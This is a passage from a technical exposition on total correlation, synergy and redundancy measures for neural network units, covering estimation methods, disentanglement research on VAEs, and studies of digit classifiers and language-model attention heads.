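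One remedy is to shuffle whole documents, so that one feature's firings in each document are paired with the other feature's firings in a different document. Each feature keeps its sequence of firings within a document. This tests whether the features are related at all, including through a shared topic. Shuffling tokens within each document keeps the topics in place, so it tests only for a relationship within documents, as does conditional total correlation with the document as the label. With either method, it helps to count the documents that contain a joint firing, because ten joint firings in ten documents are much stronger evidence than ten in one.

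For a similar reason, Hernández and colleagues treated each part of a book as one row. About 15% of the words in Darwin's book were more concentrated in a few parts than 99% of randomly scattered words would be.

### Approximations for large groups

Thirty binary units have more than a billion possible joint patterns, and no realistic sample can cover them if the units fire often. Simpler quantities can replace the full total correlation, but it matters whether they are bounds on it.

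The sum of the mutual informations of all pairs is not a bound on total correlation, because it is too high for three or more identical units and too low when one unit is the exclusive-or of two independent units.

A tree connects n units with n − 1 links and no loops, and the sum of the mutual informations on those links is a lower bound on total correlation. The Chow-Liu method finds the tree with the largest sum by repeatedly adding the strongest remaining link that doesn't close a loop. The sum is a lower bound because the units can be ordered so that each unit after the first comes after the one it links to. Total correlation is then the sum of each unit's mutual information with all earlier units, which can't be less than its mutual information with just one of them.

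The pairwise maximum-entropy model matches every pairwise table, not only those in the tree. Extra constraints can't raise the maximum entropy, so the total correlation of the pairwise model is at least that of the tree and at most the true value. Iterative proportional fitting computes the model by starting with equal probabilities and repeatedly rescaling them to match each pair's frequencies in turn until they stop changing. It needs the full table of patterns, which limits the exact version to about 20 units. Neither approximation can detect an exclusive-or, and such fits understate synergy more generally.

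The words "bee", "cell" and "wax" in Darwin's book illustrate the differences. These values follow from the figures that Hernández and colleagues report.

| Approximation | Identical fair units | Exclusive-or | "bee", "cell", "wax" | Relation to total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over all pairs | 3 | 0 | 0.335 | Can be higher or lower |
| Best tree | 2 | 0 | 0.242 | Lower bound |
| Pairwise model | 2 | 0 | 0.246 | Lower bound, at least as high as the tree |
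| Exact value | 2 | 1 | At least 0.246 | |

"Bee" and "wax" share 0.093 bits, but almost all of this comes through "cell", so the tree loses almost nothing by omitting their link.

These guarantees apply to exact probabilities. In a sample, noise makes some pairs look more dependent than they are, and the search for the best tree favors those pairs. For 100 independent units that fire often and 10,000 inputs, the pairwise mutual information in the best tree sums to about 0.05 bits, although the true total correlation is zero. Repeating the search on shuffled data shows how much of the sum is noise.

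A group can also be divided into blocks small enough for exact counting. Cheng, Hao and Carin (2020) show in *Estimating Total Correlation with Mutual Information Bounds* that the total correlation of two blocks together is the sum of their separate total correlations plus the mutual information between the blocks. Leaving out the mutual information gives another lower bound, and this one can include the dependence in an exclusive-or if all its units are in the same block.

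CorEx also gives a lower bound, because a hidden cause can't explain more than the total correlation. *Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (Kerby, White and Moon, 2024) describes two versions. One infers discrete causes by maximising a tractable lower bound. The other is faster but assumes Gaussian variables, so its value may not be a bound for other data. For example, a Gaussian formula gives 2.8 bits for two binary units with a φ of 0.99, although binary units can share at most 1 bit.

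Kerby and colleagues found that one set of causes for all inputs can miss dependencies that exist only in some of them. They therefore group similar inputs and run CorEx on each group. In a simulation with two well-separated clusters and different dependencies in each, this reduced the distance between the inferred and true groups of variables from 0.41 to 0.15. In a digit classifier, the method found sets of hidden units that the network needed for one cluster of images but hardly needed for the others. But dividing the inputs is a form of conditioning, so it can also create dependence, as in the cat-or-dog example.

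### Neural estimators

Researchers usually estimate the total correlation of continuous latent variables with a neural network. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use the density-ratio method. They take a batch of rows and permute each column across the batch, which produces approximately independent columns. A classifier then learns to distinguish original rows from permuted ones. If D(z) is the probability it gives that row z is original, the estimate in nats is the average of

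ln [D(z) / (1 − D(z))]

over original rows. For a perfect classifier and equal numbers of both kinds of row, D/(1 − D) is the probability of z divided by the product of its separate probabilities, so the average is exactly the total correlation.

An imperfect classifier can make the estimate of total correlation too high or too low. In experiments by Kim and Mnih on images of simple shapes, the estimate was consistently too low. The true total correlation still fell during training, so the estimate was good enough as a training penalty but poor as a measurement.

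A second family of estimators has a guarantee. For any function T that gives each row a score, the total correlation in nats is at least

(average of T over original rows) − ln (average of e^T over permuted rows)

In *Multimodal Classification via Total Correlation Maximization*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive this bound by extending MINE, a neural estimator of mutual information, to more than two variables. The linked coins, which agree in 80% of throws, show the effect of the second term. Suppose an overconfident network gives a score of +3 to matches and −3 to mismatches. Used as the log-ratio in the density-ratio method, these scores give an estimate of 1.8 nats, or 2.6 bits. The bound gives −0.73 bits, which is uninformative but does not exceed the true value. With the best scores, 0.47 and −0.92, both methods give the correct 0.28 bits. The bound is guaranteed not to exceed the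 true value only when the averages are exact, so one should evaluate the network on data it did not train on.

Cheng and colleagues instead estimate total correlation as a sum of mutual informations, either by adding one variable at a time or by repeatedly halving the group. They tested four estimators on four Gaussian variables with true total correlations from 2 to 10, using batches of 64. The three based on lower bounds (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE) stayed below the true value, and CLUB, based on an upper bound, stayed above it. Halving worked better for the lower bounds, and adding one variable at a time worked better for CLUB. CLUB is guaranteed to be an upper bound only when it uses the true conditional distribution, but in practice it uses a fitted network instead. Each InfoNCE term is at most the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6 bits for 64 rows.

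The errors grow with the quantity being measured. Chen (2023), in *Understanding the limitation of Total Correlation Estimation Based on Mutual Information Bounds*, repeated the Gaussian test with true values from 1 to 10, and the errors of all four estimators rose markedly. Chen blames a hidden reweighting step in the decomposition. This is doubtful, because the decomposition is exact and sampling extra variables doesn't change an average over the others. More likely, the individual estimators lose accuracy when the mutual information is large. Chen also trained a network to predict the true value from an estimator's training record, which greatly reduced the error. But the network's training and test data all came from four-variable Gaussian distributions, so the correction may not carry over to learned units.

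Sparse units are also difficult to measure. A unit that fires on 0.1% of tokens fires in only about one in sixteen batches of 64 tokens, so most batches contain no information about its dependence on other units. For small groups of binary units, counting is simpler and more accurate.

### Choosing a method

1. Choose rows that are close to independent, or plan to shuffle whole documents.
2. Multiply the number of rows by the firing rates of each pair to get its expected number of joint firings under independence.
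3. Choose a method from the table.
4. Correct for the number of pairs or groups tested, including those discarded along the way.
5. Repeat the analysis for the selected groups on new documents, because selection favours groups that chance has made look strong.

| Group size | At least five joint firings expected for every pair | Fewer expected for some pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Likelihood-ratio test with one degree of freedom | Fisher's exact test; below three expected, even a complete lack of joint firings is weak evidence of avoidance |
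| 3 | Total correlation with shuffling; three-way component for structure beyond pairs | Exact test over all tables with the same pairwise counts |
| 4 to 10 | Total correlation minus its shuffled average, if rows far outnumber patterns | Shuffled p-value, with the best tree as a lower bound |
| 11 to 20 | Pairwise model and best tree, with shuffled values for comparison | Best tree, using only pairs that pass the exact test |
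| More than 20 | Best tree or CorEx, plus exact values within small blocks | Best tree, using only pairs that pass the exact test |

For conditional total correlation, the expected counts must be large enough within each label value. If a class has only 2,000 rows and two units each fire on 1% of them, the expected number of joint firings in that class under independence is 0.2, however large the whole sample is.

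## Judging whether units are disentangled

Checking directly whether a representation is disentangled, with each unit standing for exactly one factor, requires labels for the factors, which most data lack. Total correlation needs no labels, and researchers have used it as a substitute because of a four-step argument:

1. A few factors generate the data, and they vary independently.
2. A disentangled representation has one unit for each factor, and each unit depends only on its own factor.
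3. The units of a disentangled representation are therefore independent, so their total correlation is zero.
4. Low total correlation therefore indicates disentanglement.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, because functions of independent variables are independent. The reverse inference in step 4 doesn't hold, because units that never fire have a total correlation of zero, as do units that respond only to independent noise. Kim and Mnih, who explicitly assume independent factors, call low total correlation "necessary but not sufficient" for disentangling. They give the example of a network in which only one latent variable carries information.

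Among representations that keep the information in the data, those with low total correlation may still usually be disentangled. Only experiments can test this weaker claim, because it depends on what networks learn in practice.

### Penalising total correlation

Two teams tested the claim in 2018 with variational autoencoders. The encoder of such a network turns an image x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over a few latent variables z, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a random sample of z. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the divergence of q(z|x) from a fixed distribution p(z), in which the latent variables are independent. Averaged over all images, this penalty splits into three parts:

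average KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) = I(x;z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

The average logarithm of q(z|x)/p(z) splits into three parts because the ratio is the product of q(z|x)/q(z), q(z)/Πq(zⱼ) and Πq(zⱼ)/p(z). The average logarithm of the first factor is the information that the latent variables carry about the image. The average logarithm of the second is their total correlation across the dataset. The average logarithm of the third measures how far each latent variable, taken alone, departs from its fixed distribution.

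An earlier method, β-VAE, multiplies the whole penalty by a number β greater than 1. This favours independent latent variables but also removes information about the image, so the reconstructions get worse. β-TCVAE, introduced by Chen, Li and colleagues in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, multiplies only the total correlation by β. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE leaves the ordinary penalty unchanged and adds γ times the total correlation, which gives the same objective as β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ. To estimate total correlation, FactorVAE uses the density-ratio method from the previous section, while β-TCVAE estimates q(z) from each batch of images with a formula that has a known bias.

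To judge the results, Chen and colleagues introduced the mutual information gap (MIG), which requires labels. For each factor, it subtracts the second-largest amount of information that any unit carries about the factor from the largest, then divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all factors. It is 1 if, for each factor, one unit determines the factor and no other unit carries information about it.

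Kim and Mnih trained FactorVAE and β-VAE on dSprites, a dataset of 737,280 images of simple shapes that vary in shape, size, orientation and position. They used a different score, which measures how consistently the same latent variable changes least when one factor is held fixed and the others vary. FactorVAE averaged about 0.82 at its best setting and β-VAE about 0.73, with similar reconstruction errors. Both methods found position and size but struggled with orientation and shape.

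Chen and colleagues trained 40 networks at each value of β, on dSprites and on images of synthetic faces. For β-TCVAE, the average total correlation at each β had a strong negative correlation with the average MIG, which is the best early evidence for the weaker claim. But networks trained with the same β differed widely. The better half of the β-TCVAE networks scored relatively well, while others still did poorly.

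### Independent but mixed

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee disentangled units from unlabelled data without further assumptions. Two or more independent, continuous factors can be recombined in infinitely many ways into new variables that each depend on every factor but have the same joint distribution as the factors. A decoder that first undoes the recombination produces the same images from the new variables. It is therefore impossible to tell from the images which set of variables is the real one, and units that match one set are mixed with respect to the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even for infinite data.

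The same problem arises with binary factors. Suppose objects are round half the time and red half the time, independently. The four on-off patterns of two units can be matched to the four kinds of object in 24 ways. All 24 preserve all the information and have a total correlation of zero. In eight of them, each unit follows a different factor or its opposite. In the other 16, one unit is either the mixed unit from the section on conditional total correlation, which fires for objects that are round or red but not both, or its opposite. With three factors and three units, only 48 of the 40,320 ways give disentangled units.

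The theorem allows any recombination, however contrived. Real images may have structure that makes "red" easier for a network to learn than "round or red but not both", and Locatello and colleagues accept that such a preference could be enough in practice. The question is then whether existing methods have the right preferences.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods (including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE) with six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets.

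In these methods, the encoder gives each latent variable a mean and a variance. Training uses a random sample around the mean, while researchers usually take the mean itself as the representation. As each method's penalty grew stronger, the total correlation of the samples generally fell, as intended, but that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

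Noise can make the total correlation of sampled latent variables much lower than that of their means. Suppose the means of two latent variables have a variance of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The samples then have a correlation of 0.09 and a total correlation of 0.006 bits, while the means have a total correlation of 1.2 bits. A network can therefore reduce a penalty on the samples' total correlation by adding noise, without separating the variables. Locatello and colleagues calculated both values from fitted Gaussian distributions, which capture only linear correlation, so even a low value would not establish independence.

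Locatello and colleagues also found no clear pattern when they compared six disentanglement scores with several quantities that need no labels, including the total correlation of the samples. This is compatible with the strong relationship that Chen and colleagues reported, because they averaged over 40 networks, which removes the differences between seeds. Those differences were large in Locatello and colleagues' experiments. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

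Choosing settings on one labelled dataset and transferring them to another helped little. Settings that scored best with one seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when the dataset and score stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score changed too. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended account of the study, also reports that different scores do not always agree on which models are disentangled, so the scores are imperfect evidence.

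### Dual total correlation as a penalty

In *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation*, Yeats, Liu and Li (2023) suspect that these problems arise because total correlation requires an estimate of the full joint distribution. When they tried to recover a known Gaussian distribution with the density-ratio method, it failed beyond about eight dimensions. Their Gaussian Channel Autoencoder instead trains one small classifier per latent variable to estimate that variable's distribution given all the others.

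These estimates give the information that each latent variable shares with the rest, and their sum is total correlation plus dual total correlation. Training adjusts each latent variable only to make it less useful for predicting the others, which is equivalent to reducing dual total correlation. Each term also has a weight that grows with the spread of its latent variable, because the variables were unstable during training without this weight.

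Across models trained on dSprites and on simulated signals from a particle accelerator, the logarithm of the sum had a correlation of −0.82 with MIG. Increasing the number of latent variables from 10 to 20 hardly changed the method's scores on dSprites but lowered FactorVAE's. These results suggest that dual total correlation is easier to optimise in larger groups. But it is zero in exactly the same cases as total correlation, so it can't detect the mixed unit either. Both datasets also have independent factors, so the experiments don't test the first step of the argument.

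### When the factors are correlated

Disentangled units need not have zero total correlation, because the factors they represent are correlated in most real data. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol et al., 2021) gives the example of keyboards and monitors, which tend to appear in the same photographs. Suppose two binary factors are each equally likely to be 0 or 1 and agree on 80% of inputs. Two units that copy them perfectly have a total correlation of 0.28 bits.

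Funke and colleagues prove that if two factors share information and two units are independent, at least one unit can't determine its own factor. By the chain rule, the information that two independent units lack about their own factors adds up to at least the information the factors share, which is 0.28 bits here.

The penalty may also be lower for a mixed representation than for a clean one. Suppose the first unit copies the first factor and the second fires when the two factors differ. The second unit then fires on 20% of inputs whether or not the first one does, so the units are independent, yet together they still determine both factors. A network that minimised total correlation without losing information would therefore learn this pair rather than the two clean copies.

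Mild correlation between factors need not prevent disentanglement. Chen and colleagues trained on faces that varied only in pose, and made some poses up to four times as common as others. β-TCVAE still scored better than β-VAE, although disentangled models became rarer overall.

### Penalising synergy

Ver Steeg, Brekelmans and colleagues (2017), in *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization*, had already argued for a different criterion, that good units should each be informative on their own about what we observe. They illustrate it with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". In their version, a grue object is green by day and blue by night, and a bleen object is blue by day and green by night. To work out an object's present colour from these words, one also has to know whether it is day. Neither the word nor the time of day gives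 any information about the colour on its own, as in the exclusive-or.

The method uses the observed variables, such as pixels, in place of the label, so it needs no record of the factors. It would penalise the mixed unit because that unit and the round unit carry synergistic information about whether an object's pixels are red.

Ver Steeg and colleagues measure synergy by comparing the true probability of a pixel given the units with the prediction of naive Bayes, which adds up each unit's separate evidence. For the exclusive-or, naive Bayes always predicts 50%, so the measure is 1 bit. Their autoencoder computes its decoder weights from the naive Bayes formula instead of learning them. The decoder therefore can't use information available only from combinations of units, so training encourages the encoder to put that information into single units.

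Ver Steeg and colleagues tested the method on images of three-letter handwritten words. Eight letters could appear in each position, and the training set contained only the 149 combinations that form English words, so the letters are dependent. They tested reconstruction on the other 363 combinations. They gave each method nine latent variables, enough for three on/off variables per position. The last column of the table is an entropy that is zero if each latent variable affects only one letter position.

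| Method | Error on words | Error on non-words | Spread across positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum synergy, binary | 12.9 | 48.1 | 0.56 |
| Minimum synergy, Gaussian | 58.7 | 91.3 | 0.67 |
| Independent component analysis | 49.8 | 85.2 | 0.82 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 36.0 | 73.7 | 1.07 |

Both minimum-synergy versions separated the letters better than independent component analysis. Only the binary version also reconstructed the images better, while the Gaussian version had the largest errors in the table. The task was easy in one respect, because each letter always looked the same.

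The criterion assumes that each observed variable depends on few factors, instead of assuming that factors are independent. This assumption suits images of words, since each pixel belongs to one letter. It suits a "cat or dog" label less well, because a clean cat unit and a clean dog unit are synergistic about that label. Ver Steeg and colleagues acknowledge that some synergy may be desirable or even necessary.

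### Independence given a factor

Funke and colleagues keep independence as the goal but require it only after conditioning on a factor. If unit Z₁ stands for factor S₁ and Z₂ for S₂, they require

I(Z₁;Z₂|S₁) = 0 and I(Z₁;Z₂|S₂) = 0

Two clean units satisfy both conditions even when the factors are correlated. Once we know S₁, the rest of Z₁ is noise, which carries no information about Z₂.

They first worked out exactly a case in which a linear model has to recover two factors from noisy measurements of each. The factors have a correlation of 0.8 in training and 0 in the test. The table gives the share of the factors' variance that the model explains.

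| Requirement on the units | Training (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Independent | 69.8 | 65.0 |
| Independent given each factor | 90.9 | 90.9 |

The unrestricted model uses each measurement to correct the other, which helps only while the factors remain correlated. Requiring the units to be independent makes the model mix the measurements, so the units fit neither factor well. Requiring conditional independence instead makes each unit use only its own measurement, so its performance stays the same if the factors stop being correlated.

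For neural networks, Funke and colleagues shuffle parts of the representation among examples with the same value of a factor, and train the encoder until a classifier can't distinguish shuffled representations from real ones. They tested this on photographs of celebrities in which being male and smiling had a correlation of 0.8. An ordinary classifier failed on 49% of the men who weren't smiling, a rare combination, and their conditional method failed on 25%.

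The method needs categorical labels for the factors, though not for every example, and someone must decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore. The training objective also requires each part of the representation to predict its own factor, because conditional independence alone would not detect a mixed unit that shares no information with the others.

### A definition for dependent factors

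Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, drop independence between units altogether. They call a unit minimal if it carries information about nothing but its factor, and sufficient if it carries all the information about that factor that the input contains. For units and factors that the input determines, the two scores are

minimality = I(Z;S) / H(Z)

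sufficiency = I(Z;S) / H(S)

Minimality and sufficiency are the two directions of the uncertainty coefficient from the section on total correlation. To score a whole representation, Almudévar and Ortega take the best factor for each unit and average the minimalities, then take the best unit for each factor and average the sufficiencies.

The next table compares the measures on two factors, "round" and "red", each present half the time. In every row, the second unit is meant to represent "red". The third column gives the information that the second unit shares with the other units once we know whether the object is red.

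| Factors and units | Total correlation | Shared given "red" | MIG | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors; one copy of each | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent factors; second unit mixed | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent factors; one copy of each and a duplicate of "round" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Factors agree on 80% of inputs; one copy of each | 0.28 | 0 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
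| Factors agree on 80% of inputs; second unit mixed | 0 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Total correlation can't distinguish the first two rows and ranks the last two in the wrong order. MIG penalizes the perfect copies in the fourth row because each unit also carries information about the other factor. Minimality and sufficiency are both 1 in the fourth row, but they are also 1 in the third, so they don't detect duplicates.

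Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets and introduced dependence between the factors during evaluation. As dependence increased, most scores became poorer predictors of how well a classifier could recover a factor from a single latent variable. Sufficiency remained a good predictor, but this is largely expected because it measures how much information a single latent variable contains about a factor, which is almost what the classifier tests. The result for minimality is more informative, since it had a strong and stable correlation with a measure of whether each latent variable stays the same when the other factors change. Sufficiency and minimality both require labels for the factors.

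### Known concepts in language models

The experiments so far used images, but in December 2025 Mueller, Lee and colleagues asked similar questions about language models in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated 382,459 training sentences from an artificial grammar and labelled each for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They repeated the training with correlations from 0 to 1 between positive sentiment and science as the subject area.

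They passed the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations. For comparison, they also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that learn each concept from its labels. Their first score is the correlation between each concept and its best-correlated feature, averaged over concepts and measured on test sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated.

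Probes did much better than sparse autoencoders until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9. Their scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. Sparse shift autoencoders, which train on differences between pairs of sentences, kept the same score even at a correlation of 1.

Further scores showed why the autoencoders lagged behind. Most features were informative about only one concept, so by these scores they were largely disentangled, but each concept was split over many features. Simple classifiers generally needed about ten features to recover a concept nearly as well as possible.

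Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the features also control concepts separately. They set the best feature for one concept value, such as positive sentiment, to five times its highest activation in the training data. They used a probe on the model's last layer to measure how the likelihood of every concept value changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended value's likelihood divided by the sum of the changes for all values of the other three concepts. A feature that affects only its own concept would have very high selectivity. The table gives the averages.

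| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.29 means that the feature changed its own concept value 29% as much as it changed the seven to nine unrelated values combined. Correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on selectivity. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the side effects didn't come from interactions between features.

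Features can therefore score well on disentanglement without giving separate control over concepts. The size of this discrepancy is uncertain because setting a feature to five times its maximum pushes the model far outside its normal range, which might cause some of the side effects. The grammar also produces much simpler text than people write and covers only four concepts.

The study didn't calculate total correlation, but its design shows how misleading the measure could be. If two concepts were each present half the time and had a correlation of 0.9, two units that each tracked one of them perfectly would still have a total correlation of 0.71 bits.

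### What one must know first

Each of the three measures can provide evidence against disentanglement, but only in combination with knowledge about the factors.

Using total correlation to judge whether units are disentangled requires knowing how strongly the factors depend on each other. If each unit depends on only one factor, apart from independent noise, and no two units share a factor, the units' total correlation can't exceed that of the factors. This limit is zero only if the factors are independent. A value above the limit, after correcting for bias, shows that a unit mixes factors, that two units depend on the same factor, or that the units share an influence missing from the list of factors.

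Using conditional total correlation to judge disentanglement requires labeling a factor on every input and deciding which unit represents it. A unit that responds only to its own factor shares no information with any other unit once that factor is known, even if the factors are correlated. If a pair of units has positive conditional total correlation given the factor assigned to one of them, that unit also responds to something else.

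Interaction information also requires the label to be a single factor that one of the two units stands for, not a union such as "cat or dog". Its value then can't be negative for clean units, because the conditional term is zero.

Units can pass all three tests without being disentangled, because a mixed unit can be independent of every other unit whichever factor we condition on. To confirm disentanglement, we have to check that each unit determines its factor and that the factor determines the unit, which requires labels for every factor that matters. Nobody has all those labels for the text that a large language model trains on, so we can judge the model's features only against the concepts that someone has labelled.

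## Judging whether units are redundant

Judging redundancy is easier than judging disentanglement in that it doesn't require a record of the factors behind the data. But it does require choosing what the units might be redundant about, such as a class label, the input or the units' own later states. Researchers have tried all three in trained networks, and they disagree about whether the layers closest to the output are redundant or synergistic.

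### Digit classifiers

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, trained 20 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with three hidden layers of 20 units and at least 96% accuracy. In every layer, they looked for the groups of units with the highest and lowest O-information, counting the digit label as one of the variables. They searched small groups exhaustively and built larger ones by adding one unit at a time to the best group so far. Redundancy dominated in the first layer and synergy in the last. Clauw and colleagues suggest that early units detect features that many digits share, such as edges, while late units specialise.

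They then restarted training on only the most synergistic units and froze the rest. Accuracy fell less than when they chose the units at random or by each unit's own information about the label, and those two methods did about equally badly.

Gutknecht and colleagues found the opposite trend in ten networks trained to classify digits. Three of the hidden layers had five units each, so those layers were directly comparable. A deterministic network with continuous activations can in theory keep all the information about its input in every layer, which makes its information values meaningless. To avoid this, they limited activations to eight levels and randomly rounded each one to one of the two nearest levels, during both training and measurement. They treated the 60,000 training images as the whole population and calculated the information exactly, so their results describe how the networks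 encode those images and may not apply to new ones.

In all ten runs, the average degree of redundancy about the label at the end of training was lower in the first of the three layers than in either deeper layer. The average degree of vulnerability fell during training in every layer and was highest in the first. Deeper layers therefore carried information about the label in more units and depended less on any one of them. The ranking of the two deeper layers varied between runs. Using six or ten levels instead of eight gave the same main trends.

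Studies of pairs can miss this kind of organisation. Gutknecht and colleagues discuss earlier work by Tax and colleagues, who sampled pairs of units from a different type of network, found that unique information increased during training, and interpreted this as specialisation. But suppose ten units copy one bit and ten others copy a second, independent bit. Just over half of all pairs then combine units from different groups and show no redundancy, although every unit has nine duplicates.

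### Dropout and lesions

Dropout silences randomly chosen units during training, which should push a network to store the same information in several places. Kerby and colleagues tested this on ten pairs of digit classifiers with the same initial weights, using dropout at a rate of 0.5 in one network of each pair. They ran a linear version of CorEx on one cluster of test images, mostly fours and nines, and added up the total correlation that the first five hidden causes explained in each layer. They repeated the experiment with an extra hidden layer.

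| Hidden layer | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| First of two | 31.2 | 27.2 |
| Second of two | 51.9 | 98.1 |
| First of three | 33.7 | 26.4 |
| Second of three | 40.8 | 95.9 |
| Third of three | 76.1 | 162.4 |

Total correlation rose with depth, and dropout roughly doubled it in every layer but the first. Kerby and colleagues suggest that the first layer extracts basic features, such as clusters of pixels, and that duplicating them helps little. The values rely on a Gaussian formula, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the values themselves. The measure also does not use the label. It is computed only from a cluster of similar images, so it mostly reflects variation within a kind of digit, such as slant or thickness, and much less the differences between digits.

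Gutknecht and colleagues used a milder form of dropout, silencing one random unit in a five-unit layer for each image. Vulnerability in that layer fell to about a hundredth of its former value, while accuracy hardly changed. Redundancy rose moderately, and only in the first of the three layers. Dropout thus protected the label information against the loss of any one unit without making many more units informative on their own.

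They also tested whether a unit's contribution to vulnerability predicts the damage from removing it. In the fully trained networks, they set each unit to zero in turn and recorded the fall in accuracy on test images. The average fall was between 2.8% and 16.9%, depending on the layer, but less than 0.3% in layers trained with dropout. The rank correlation between units' contributions to vulnerability and the damage was 0.72 across all layers, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the first, second and third layers. Common shortcuts, such as the size of a unit's weights, largely failed to predict the damage.

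Vulnerability gives a lower bound on the damage from removing a unit, since no later layer can recover information about the label that is lost with it. The damage can be greater because the network's fixed weights may be unable to use information that remains in other units. A unit with zero vulnerability can therefore still matter to the network with its current weights.

The same measures are harder to interpret in large layers. Gutknecht and colleagues applied them to autoencoders that compress and rebuild photographs of faces, with layers of up to 2,048 units and the input image as the label. Decoder layers were more redundant than encoder layers of the same size, perhaps because they represent less information. Vulnerability was zero in every layer when the narrowest layer had 128 units. But 100,000 training images have an entropy of only 16.6 bits, and 127 units with eight levels each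 can give every image its own pattern, so vulnerability would be zero almost regardless of what the network had learned. The results are more informative for networks with 12 to 20 units in the narrowest layer. Among these, networks with fewer units in that layer had lower redundancy and higher vulnerability.

### Attention heads in language models

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components of a language model that collect information from earlier tokens. They prompted models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families with six kinds of task, from correcting grammar to writing a consoling dialogue. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at each of the 100 tokens a model generated in response. In DeepSeek V2 Lite, they instead recorded the experts, alternative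 sub-networks that each process only some of the tokens.

For each pair of heads, one study measured how much information the two heads' series carry about their own next values, and used an extension of partial information decomposition to find the parts that stay redundant or synergistic from one token to the next. It then ranked the heads by average synergy and by average redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other. By this measure, middle layers were the most synergistic in every model, and early and late layers were the most redundant. In Pythia-1B, which has published training checkpoints, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

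The rank differences add up to zero over all heads, so some heads will look synergistic even if redundancy exceeds synergy in every pair. The result therefore shows that synergy is relatively stronger in the middle layers, but not that it exceeds redundancy there.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) adds that the attention-head study's method detects only synergy between two heads, not synergy that needs three or more. Rosas is an author of both papers. According to Riedl and Rosas, the study takes the smaller of the two mutual informations as the redundancy, which in general is only an upper limit on it. Like Williams and Beer's original measure, this choice can count different information as shared. When it does, a basic decomposition overestimates synergy by the same amount.

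Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads. Adding noise to redundant heads reduced it least, as expected if redundant parts can stand in for one another. However, synergy varies with depth, and the most synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers. These comparisons therefore don't separate the effect of synergy from the effect of position, as a comparison among heads in the same layer would.

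A further experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train only half of the heads. Over five runs each, training the synergistic half gave higher accuracy than training a random half, and much higher accuracy than training the redundant half. Training on example solutions instead gave no significant difference between the halves.

### Why conclusions about late layers conflict

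| Study | Units | What the information is about | Estimate | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauw and colleagues | Best groups among 20 units | The digit and the other units | Gaussian formula | Synergistic |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | All 5 units of a layer | The digit | Exact counts, training images | Redundant |
| Kerby and colleagues | All units of a layer | The other units | Gaussian formula, five causes | High total correlation |
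| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Pairs of attention heads | The pair's next state | Pairwise decomposition, ranks | Relatively redundant |

These studies could disagree even about the same layer. Suppose a layer has ten units, each of which fires for one digit, and all digits are equally common. Exact probabilities give these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Total correlation of the ten units | 1.37 bits |
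| O-information of the ten units | −1.95 bits |
| O-information of the ten units and the label | +1.37 bits |
| Interaction information of two of the units and the label | +0.02 bits |
| Average degree of redundancy | 1.41 |
| Average degree of vulnerability | 0 |

Without the label, synergy dominates, because any two units provide little information about each other but any nine determine the tenth. With the label, redundancy dominates, because a silent unit also provides a little information about the digit, and this overlaps with what the other units provide. A pairwise study would find almost nothing. Vulnerability is zero because, when nine units are silent, it can be inferred that the tenth should fire.

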